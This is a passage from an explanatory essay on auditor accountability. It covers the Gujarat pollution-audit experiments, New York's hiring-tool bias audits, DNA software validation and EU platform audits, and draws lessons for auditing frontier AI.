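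Companies also leave long, overlapping records. Castell's customers and banks hold their own versions of its transactions, and errors from past years help its auditor to estimate inherent risk. An auditor asking whether a new model could help with a cyberattack has no comparable history. Sampling is also harder for AI systems. Castell's auditor can draw from a complete list of receivables, but the possible inputs to a generative model are effectively unlimited, as Park and colleagues point out. Forty-one harmless answers don't support the same calculation as 41 dollars sampled without error, because there is no fixed list of inputs to draw from and an attacker won't choose inputs at random.

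Castell's balance on December 31 doesn't change during the audit, even if later evidence changes what the auditor knows about it. But a developer can retrain a model or change the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit report to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

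Castell's auditor can also add different faults together in dollars, whereas Larkfield's has no common unit for gaps in biology and cyberattack testing.

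## Private auditors and public inspectors: who holds each to account

The auditor of Castell's accounts must justify its judgements to a second partner and, if the PCAOB picks that audit, to outside inspectors. When Larkfield's auditor decides whether the company's testing was "adequate", only Larkfield can demand an explanation. The two auditors may be equally competent, but they work under different accountability regimes. An accountability regime is the set of people and bodies an auditor must answer to, and what they can do if the answer doesn't satisfy them.

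Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone does not meet this definition. Larkfield's auditor could publish every detail of its methods and still not be accountable to the public, because the public has no right to question it and no way to penalise it.

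Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick, two American scholars of public administration, described four kinds of accountability in *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987). They sorted them by whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation, and by how tight it is:

- **Bureaucratic** accountability is tight control from inside, as when a supervisor gives orders and checks that staff follow them.
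- **Legal** accountability is tight control from outside, as when a court enforces a law or a contract.
- **Professional** accountability is loose control from inside. Managers defer to experts and judge them by the standards of their profession.
- **Political** accountability is loose control from outside, as when an official tries to satisfy voters, legislators or other constituents.

Romzek and Dubnick studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986. The evening before, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had advised against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Romzek and Dubnick argued that NASA had once relied mainly on professional accountability, but political and budget pressures had pushed it towards bureaucratic and political accountability, which suited its technical work badly. If they were right,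 more accountability can make decisions worse when the people asking the questions care about the schedule and don't understand the engineering. An auditor deciding whether five test logs out of six are enough needs to answer to someone who understands that kind of evidence.

### Two regimes compared

The table applies the four kinds of accountability to private audit firms and public inspectorates. Romzek and Dubnick wrote about government, so the private column applies their scheme more loosely, especially in treating the client as a constituent.

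| | Private auditor | Public inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Partners and the firm's own quality reviewers | Senior officials and the minister above them |
| Legal | The contract with the client, and negligence law | The statute that gives the agency its powers, and the courts |
| Professional | The licensing body | The professions to which its staff belong |
| Political | The client, and the firm's reputation with other clients and readers | The legislature, with reports from a national audit office |
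| Typical failure | Dependence on the client | Political pressure, or too few staff and too little money |

A private auditor's client usually reacts first, because it reads the draft report and can hire someone else next year. Courts, licensing bodies and other readers act later, if they act at all. Negligence law may not help the people who relied on the report. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the audited accounts when buying its shares. A licensing body can end an auditor's career, but only if it learns of the bad work. Similarly, an auditor's mistakes damage its reputation only if readers discover them.

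A public inspectorate has no client to lose, but its minister can redirect it and the legislature can cut its budget. Courts can stop it from exceeding its powers, but they are much less willing to review a decision not to act. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. An inspector's decision to leave a factory alone is therefore often final in practice.

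Helland (1998) found that the economic situation of the surrounding community affected which firms regulators chose to inspect. He concluded that targeting inspections allows interest groups to influence them. A more charitable reading is that inspectors gave weight to local jobs, as their legislature may have wanted. Outsiders would struggle to tell which explanation was right unless the agency recorded its reasons.

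Shortage of resources is a more ordinary problem. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems across fields including finance, health care and transport. They found that public agencies lack the staff to inspect everyone, so they more often inspect in response to a complaint or a rough estimate of risk. They also report that the US Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited data when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

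An independent agency can also examine the wrong thing. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's standards institute, NIST, ran regular tests of facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers published their own audit. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

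### Changing who chooses the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, uses both private auditors and public inspectors to control factory pollution. The same four economists ran a randomised experiment on each, in partnership with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The private audits began in 1996, when the High Court of Gujarat decided that inspections weren't working and ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

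In practice the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. In Bovens's terms, the regulator was a forum that could punish the auditors but hardly ever questioned them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

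Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
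- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

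Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old system, to check both groups of auditors against an independent measurement.

Under the old system, auditors reported false readings. The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, but backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while backchecks found only 19% in that range. A reading there showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

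Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings across all pollutants as within the limits, while backchecks at the plants found about 56%. The reform cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. Auditors under the reformed system still put 39% of soot and dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

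Some audit firms, 15 out of 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings across the two systems and found they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants, so better auditors did not explain the difference. A direct comparison of the same firms' readings with backchecks gave a result in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and was too imprecise to be conclusive.

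The plants responded too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water will use up, this was a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average plant without further treatment of its waste water discharged 191.

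That average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The cuts came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants just over a limit, but in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by more than ten times.

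### What the audit experiment shows about judgement

Most of the auditors' false reports involved little judgement. A reading is either above the limit or below it, and an auditor who writes down 140 without taking a sample has made up the result. The experiment still shows how strongly a client can influence an auditor, even when a false report is easy to disprove. Larkfield's auditor faces similar pressure when it interprets "adequate", and is much less likely to be caught if it gives in.

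The remedy applies less well to AI audits than the diagnosis does. A backcheck works because the second engineer measures the same thing with the same equipment. If a second auditor disagreed about whether Larkfield's testing was adequate, that would only be another opinion, and Joyce's experiment showed that experienced auditors honestly differ. Bonuses for agreeing with a checker would teach auditors to predict the checker's opinion, which could discourage unusual judgements that turn out to be right.

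Backchecks could still cover the factual parts of an AI audit. A checker could rerun a sample of the tests that the auditor says it ran, or confirm that the logs cited in the report exist. Reruns would need the same versions of the model and its surrounding software, and results would vary somewhat even if the auditor had reported them accurately.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call those figures far from definitive. The regulator was convinced enough to issue new guidelines in January 2015 with random assignment of auditors, a central pool or fixed fees, and random checks, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

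### Who should pay the auditor?

The Gujarat experiment changed four things together, so its result can't show that the client should never pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that these changes depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors still compete to be lenient. If someone else chooses the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, auditors will skip the sampling. And if auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and carry on as before, or share it with the plant.

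The researchers had some separate evidence on the bonus and the backchecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. The bonus probably caused the jump, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else could have changed at the same moment. They also found tentative evidence that the backchecks mattered by themselves. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been backchecked.

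Who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as who pays. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish between auditors whom the auditee selects, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again, and auditors whom a public body appoints, who have a reason to do the work well. They add that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting. Under a levy, the auditee would still pay but could not withhold the money from an auditor it disliked.

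Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The comparison was not an experiment, and the agencies may have differed in other ways.

Client payment lets a company hire an auditor quickly and pick one that understands its business. A new financial auditor may need months to learn a client's books, so frequent random reassignment would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues accept this and suggest longer assignments in such fields. They also accept that a few large firms with valuable reputations may resist pressure better than many small ones, though they doubt reputation is enough without regulatory oversight.

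Reformers have had limited success in finance. When Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, three former chairmen of the SEC testified that companies should have to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea, but the act did restrict the other services auditors could sell to their clients.

Public funding makes auditors dependent on the government instead of the client. A legislature that dislikes an agency's findings can cut its budget, and a regulator's leadership can turn over quickly, as it did at the PCAOB. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI audits with a mixture of public money and industry fees. The Gujarat study did not test that arrangement, because the researchers raised the money for their central pool themselves and industry had no levy to lobby against.

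Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified for the same measurements. The groups that test frontier AI are far more specialised, so a random draw could assign experts in biological weapons to assess a model's hacking skills. Stein and colleagues suggest that someone other than the developer appoint firms from a pool according to their expertise. Whoever chose the auditors would then be exercising judgement too, and would have to be accountable for it.

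### Choosing whom to inspect

The second Gujarat experiment concerned the regulator's own inspectors. The board oversees about 20,000 plants and has wide discretion over which to visit and what to do afterwards. For example, inspectors visited one plant in September 2008, and the board ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment within weeks, but after two more inspections the board ordered it closed again in May. The plant then changed its production process twice, and the board lifted the order in June.

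In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment. They roughly doubled inspections at half of the plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were receiving extra visits. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that these officials treated both groups alike once they had inspection results.

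Doubling the inspections had little effect. In one analysis in the supplement, 59.5% of readings at the comparison plants met the legal limits, and extra inspections raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points. Average pollution fell by less than 0.02 standard deviations. Neither change was statistically significant, although another analysis found weak evidence that compliance rose. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' article for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, explains that most of the plants that improved would otherwise have been slightly over the limit.

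Plants had the means to comply, since most had the required equipment and it worked when they ran it. The board had the power to punish plants but used it mainly against extreme polluters. The extra random visits uncovered no more extreme polluters, because inspectors already knew about many of them and visited them often. An average plant could expect to escape punishment even if inspectors came every day.

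Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate the value of the board's discretion over which plants to inspect. In the model, the board has imperfect information about how much each plant pollutes and sends its inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. Each plant compares the cost of running its equipment with the penalties it expects. The researchers used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities, then simulated different ways of allocating the same number of visits. In the simulations, visits the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. The model estimates that half of the plants received less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten.

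The threefold figure comes from the simulation, because no group of plants in the experiment received extra visits chosen by the board. The figure therefore depends on the assumption that officials target plants to cut pollution. If officials spared plants with powerful friends, as Helland's findings give reason to fear, the model could be wrong about some of their choices. The finding that random visits uncovered no additional extreme polluters is stronger evidence, because it comes directly from the experiment and shows that the board knew something useful about where to look.

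Even so, the board knew little about how much plants polluted. Inspectors estimated a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each. Microeconomic Insights compares the board's harsh but rare penalties to impounding one speeding car in a hundred. The researchers favour better measurement, such as sensors that report continuously, and milder penalties that plants can expect for every violation.

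Evidence from California suggests that discretion is also valuable in places richer than Gujarat. Kang and Silveira modelled the enforcement of water quality rules there, where regulators punish similar violations differently. They estimate that a uniform policy would increase violations because it would stop regulators from using what they know about each polluter. That result concerns penalties and also comes from a model.

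Discretion of this kind is valuable only to an inspector who knows the field. The Gujarat board had built up its knowledge over years of visits to thousands of plants, but a new AI inspectorate would start without that experience. Because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, choosing which developer to inspect would be easier than choosing which models, risks and internal records to examine. Some random checks, like those among the PCAOB's inspections, would be worthwhile at first, because an agency that looks only where it suspects trouble can't find out what it is missing elsewhere.

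### Nine regimes and a division of work for AI

Stein and colleagues looked at nine existing audit regimes to work out when public bodies should do the auditing themselves. The cases were:

- the safety of civil aircraft;
- radio devices;
- medical software;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and electricity networks, which they counted as three regimes;
- company accounts;
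- financial securities;
- large online platforms.

All were American except the last, which they took from the European Union.

The researchers divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three parts. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies oversaw the auditors.

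Public bodies were more involved in audits that the researchers call "critical". Criticality combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information that an auditor must see. Public bodies were also more involved in industries with a few large companies. Governments left more of the work to private firms where there were many products to check, as with radio devices.

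They derived a procedure for AI from these patterns. A government should first ask how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. If not, the government should ask who has, or could most cheaply build, the necessary staff, skills and access. It can then choose the type of auditor whose strengths suit the audit.

For frontier AI, this gives public bodies a direct role in testing for the most serious dangers, especially when the tests require access to a model's inner workings. Under government oversight, private firms could audit a developer's management and security and run tests that need only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. The researchers suggest that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this work, though they call their estimates rough. Government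 bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute already do some of this testing.

Stein and colleagues observed who audits in each industry but did not measure whether the audits worked, a gap they partly acknowledge. Following earlier theory, they assumed that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the conditions. But if governments took over aircraft certification because crashes make headlines, the pattern would reflect political pressure and would not show how governments ought to allocate audits. The study also covers only nine cases, and some of its measures are crude. The researchers gauged uncertainty about risk partly by the length of international technical standards, and public concern by the number of Google News results.

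Stein and colleagues would let the auditee select its auditor only if people understand the risks well and the testing procedure is standardised. Gujarat's pollution audits came close to meeting both conditions, with numerical limits and routine laboratory methods, but auditors still falsified their results. Standard methods made the cheating detectable, but someone had to repeat the measurements to find it. The rule should also require someone independent of the auditee to check the auditor's work regularly.

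Their treatment of security audits is also hard to reconcile with their own criteria. They describe these audits as sensitive because advanced AI matters to national security. Under the first step of their procedure, that counts in favour of a public auditor, and in their nuclear case public bodies judge cybersecurity. Yet they assign security audits of AI developers to private firms, mainly because security auditing is a mature profession with established methods. That may be the right choice, since governments also leak information and may lack skilled staff. But they have let the existing supply of expertise outweigh criticality, and their procedure has no rule for when it should.

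Even in aviation, where control is clearly public, a regulator can depend on the company it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The agency had the legal authority to certify the aircraft but relied on Boeing for much of the knowledge it needed to do so. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest.

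A public AI auditor could easily end up in the same position if it relied on developers to design the tests and explain the results. Stein and colleagues therefore advise public institutes to carry out some audits themselves, partly to build expertise. Doing so would also help officials oversee private auditors, because officials who had never tested a model would struggle to tell which reports to check more closely.

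## Audits of hiring tools, DNA software and online platforms

Gujarat's pollution auditors compared laboratory readings with numerical limits, so a second engineer could show that a report was false. Software auditors rarely have such precise criteria. New York City tried to provide them for hiring tools by writing a formula into its rules. US forensic laboratories test their DNA software against a standard with instructions to "consider" some matters and do "sufficient" studies of others. The European Union asks audit firms to judge whether the largest online platforms have taken "reasonable" measures against risks to society.

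### New York's impact ratio

Under New York's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) describes the law as the first to create a system of third-party audits for AI.

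The audit centres on a number called the impact ratio. The city's NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formula:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a retailer uses a tool that picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of race and sex.

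US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Penrose's tool has a ratio below 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor therefore has to report the ratio but need not judge how serious it is.

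Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. A critique called *Local Law 144* (2023), whose contact author works for the audit firm Holistic AI, argues that this measure doesn't capture differences elsewhere in the range of scores and can underestimate bias. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. An auditor who follows the rule exactly will report an impact ratio of 1.0, which indicates equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 4% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25.

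*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that equal selection ratios don't show that a tool evaluates qualifications accurately or treats individuals without bias. Choosing applicants by lottery would produce a ratio close to 1.0 if enough people applied. The paper acknowledges that the city's choice was practical, because an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job.

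### How the data change the answer

The rule specifies the calculation but lets the employer and the auditor choose much of the data. The table shows how much Penrose's result could change.

| Data used | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's own applicants | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Penrose pooled with a second employer, which selected 400 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women | 440 of 1,100 | 420 of 1,100 | 0.95 |
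| Penrose's own, plus 20 applicants of unknown sex who were in fact all women and all rejected | 40 of 100 | 30 of 120 | 0.63 |
| The same, but the tool selected all 20 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 120 | 1.00 (men fall to 0.96) |

An employer may legally rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The pooled data can come from employers hiring for different kinds of jobs. Penrose could publish the 0.95, and readers could not work out the 0.75 from it.

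Pooling can also create an apparent disparity where none exists. Suppose one employer's tool selects 10% of men and 10% of women from 300 male and 100 female applicants, and another's selects 50% of each from 100 men and 300 women. Together they select 80 of 400 men and 160 of 400 women, so the ratio of the men's selection rate to the women's is 0.5.

Applicants who don't state their sex or race drop out of the calculation. The auditor has to report how many there were, and in the city's own worked example there were 250 of them beside 2,571 people whose details were known. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much such people could matter. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

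*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The last two rows of the table apply these limits to Penrose. Both rows are extreme cases, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, Native American women are the only combination of race and sex with a ratio below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The tool selected 7 out of 17 of them, for a ratio of 0.79. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. An auditor could reasonably do so, because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

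If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The department has not said what counts as significant, and it requires only an explanation of where test data came from. It also does not require data from a particular time period. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's records that would produce excellent results.

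*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Penrose's recruiters might correct the tool's bias at interview or make it worse, and an audit of the tool alone would miss either effect.

### Whether the law applies at all

The employer makes the most important decision, whether its tool needs an audit, before any auditor arrives. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the final rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If Penrose gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and two other factors 30% each, the tool needs an audit. If Penrose gives the same tool's score 40%, an interview 40% and a written test 20%,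 the tool doesn't need one, because its score no longer outweighs every other factor.

According to Groves and colleagues, companies that sell hiring tools lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. The test stayed, and applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the law.

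*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of 391 employers, found published audits from only 18, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting that figure. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool at all.

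### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

That finding is compatible with the result in Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, where 96% of ratios were above 0.8, although it sounds worse. The city's worked example contains 23 ratios. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about six in ten audits of that size would contain at least one. Real ratios aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that readers need a rule for judging many ratios at once, which the law doesn't provide.

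Missing data on applicants' race or sex makes many reassuring ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, this information was unknown for some applicants. Among the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate limits, 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

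Other findings undermine the comparability that a formula is supposed to provide:

- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors had often disagreed about which groups were eligible for that role.
- About one report in six used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate.
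- Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the same vendor, HireVue, seemed to contain some of the same underlying results. Pooling may explain this, but readers could not tell how much of each employer's own data was included.
- In 62% of audits, it was unclear which jobs the tool had screened people for.

Two employers that both publish a ratio of 0.9 may therefore have measured different things. Published audits are also an unrepresentative sample, because an employer may commission an audit and then decide not to publish it.

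Auditors had noticed many of the same problems. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but thought it ineffective. Several said that vendors' reluctance to hand over data was a serious obstacle, since the law places duties on the employer that uses a tool but none on the company that makes it. Auditors also described clients who lacked demographic data. One client had assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. The city prohibits this, and it also prohibits guessing people's race or sex from their names, which auditors themselves often did.

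The people auditing hiring tools disagreed about whether an auditor should also give advice. Some offered advice on fixing a tool as well as auditing it. Others thought an auditor who gives advice loses independence, and two declined to call themselves auditors for that reason. Some employers had given the job to one of their own departments, although the final rule excludes anyone who works for the employer. The city doesn't approve auditors in advance, so this could continue until somebody complained.

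### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations itself. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out the bias audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

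When the department and the Comptroller reviewed the same 32 companies, the department found one problem and the Comptroller found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. Their counts differed this much even though the law's publication requirements are among its plainest. The totals don't show how much of the gap came from differing interpretations and how much from careless checking, but the Comptroller's complaint about inaccurate reviews suggests that carelessness played a part.

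The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Three city agencies have also adopted a policy statement on AI enforcement, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

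Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but the impact ratio will still measure the same thing. Illinois regulates the outcome instead. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

### DNA software and a looser standard

Crime laboratories often find DNA from several people mixed together, for example on a weapon. Probabilistic genotyping software helps them assess whether a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. It produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the laboratory's results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

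Before using such a program in real cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples whose contributors it knows. In 2020 a US standards body published a standard for these tests, ASB 018. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five test reports from four laboratories, all on STRmix, with that standard. It calls the tests audits, using the broad definition in *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which includes checks by anyone separate from the team that built the system. A laboratory that tests software it wants to use is not an independent auditor in the stricter sense, and in at least one case the developer seems to have done some or all of the work.

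All five laboratories' reports could be read as meeting the standard, but none achieved everything it was meant to ensure. Each laboratory was meant to find out where the program becomes unreliable and limit its use accordingly, but the standard never requires a laboratory to state any limits. None of the five reports used the program's errors to rule out any type of sample.

The reports also avoided describing errors as failures. New York City's laboratory wrote that some false positives, results that pointed to someone whose DNA was not in the sample, were "not a failure of STRmix". In the Maryland State Police's tests, as many as 1.3% of results were false positives, and the program missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. The police laboratory concluded that the program had performed as expected. Neither the report nor the standard specified an unacceptable error rate. Whether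 1.3% is tolerable is a value judgement, and a defence lawyer might disagree with the police laboratory that runs the software.

An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a DNA mixture and enter that number into the program, and a wrong number can change the result. In one set of New York tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. ASB 018 requires laboratories to evaluate what the user enters and to address the program's accuracy, but in separate clauses. A laboratory can therefore comply by testing accuracy with the correct numbers and checking in a separate experiment whether different numbers raise or lower the likelihood ratio. What matters to a defendant is how often the program and the analyst together get the answer wrong, and the standard doesn't require laboratories to measure that.

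Two of the reports show how differently laboratories can meet the same requirements.

| | New York City, STRmix version 2.7 | Maryland State Police, STRmix version 2.9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person mixtures in the main tests | 169 | 30 |
| Five-person mixtures in the main tests | 40 | 17 |
| Samples used to check that repeated runs agree | 8, with two to five contributors | 1, with four contributors |
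| Number of contributors entered | The analyst's estimate | The true number |
| Mixtures of relatives' DNA, which are easier to confuse | No tests designed for them | Tests designed for them |

New York ran more tests and made them more realistic, but Maryland tested a known weakness that New York did not. The standard requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word or require laboratories to justify their numbers, so it gives a judge no basis for ranking the two.

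Judges rely on such reports. Jin and colleagues describe two federal cases in which courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. Courts can exclude results on this ground only if the laboratory has stated a range. In another case, the court treated compliance with ASB 018 as a reason to admit the evidence. A laboratory that wants its results admitted can therefore benefit more from a vague standard than from a precise one.

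Jin and colleagues deliberately interpreted every ambiguous requirement in the laboratories' favour, to find out how little the standard requires. An accreditation inspector might be stricter. The study also covered only five of the hundred or so reports that probably exist. Only Maryland claimed to follow ASB 018 in its report, and three of the other reports were older than the standard. This makes the study weaker evidence of how laboratories respond to ASB 018, but if laboratories could satisfy the standard with work they had finished before it existed, it required little that they weren't already doing. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve this software, so they know it unusually well and may have started out critical of it.

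### "Reasonable" measures on online platforms

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have a much broader scope. The Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report.

Some of the duties are easy to check, such as publishing a report on content moderation every six months, because an auditor can look up the dates. Others leave much more to interpretation. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", which *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* groups under illegal content, fundamental rights, democratic processes, and other matters such as public health and gender-based violence. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks. The law does not prescribe a method for assessing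 the algorithms, so each platform largely chooses its own, and the auditor has to decide whether the choice was good enough.

An auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The comments are remarks that don't substantially affect the outcome. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion on some point must explain why, which works like a disclaimer of opinion for a single duty.

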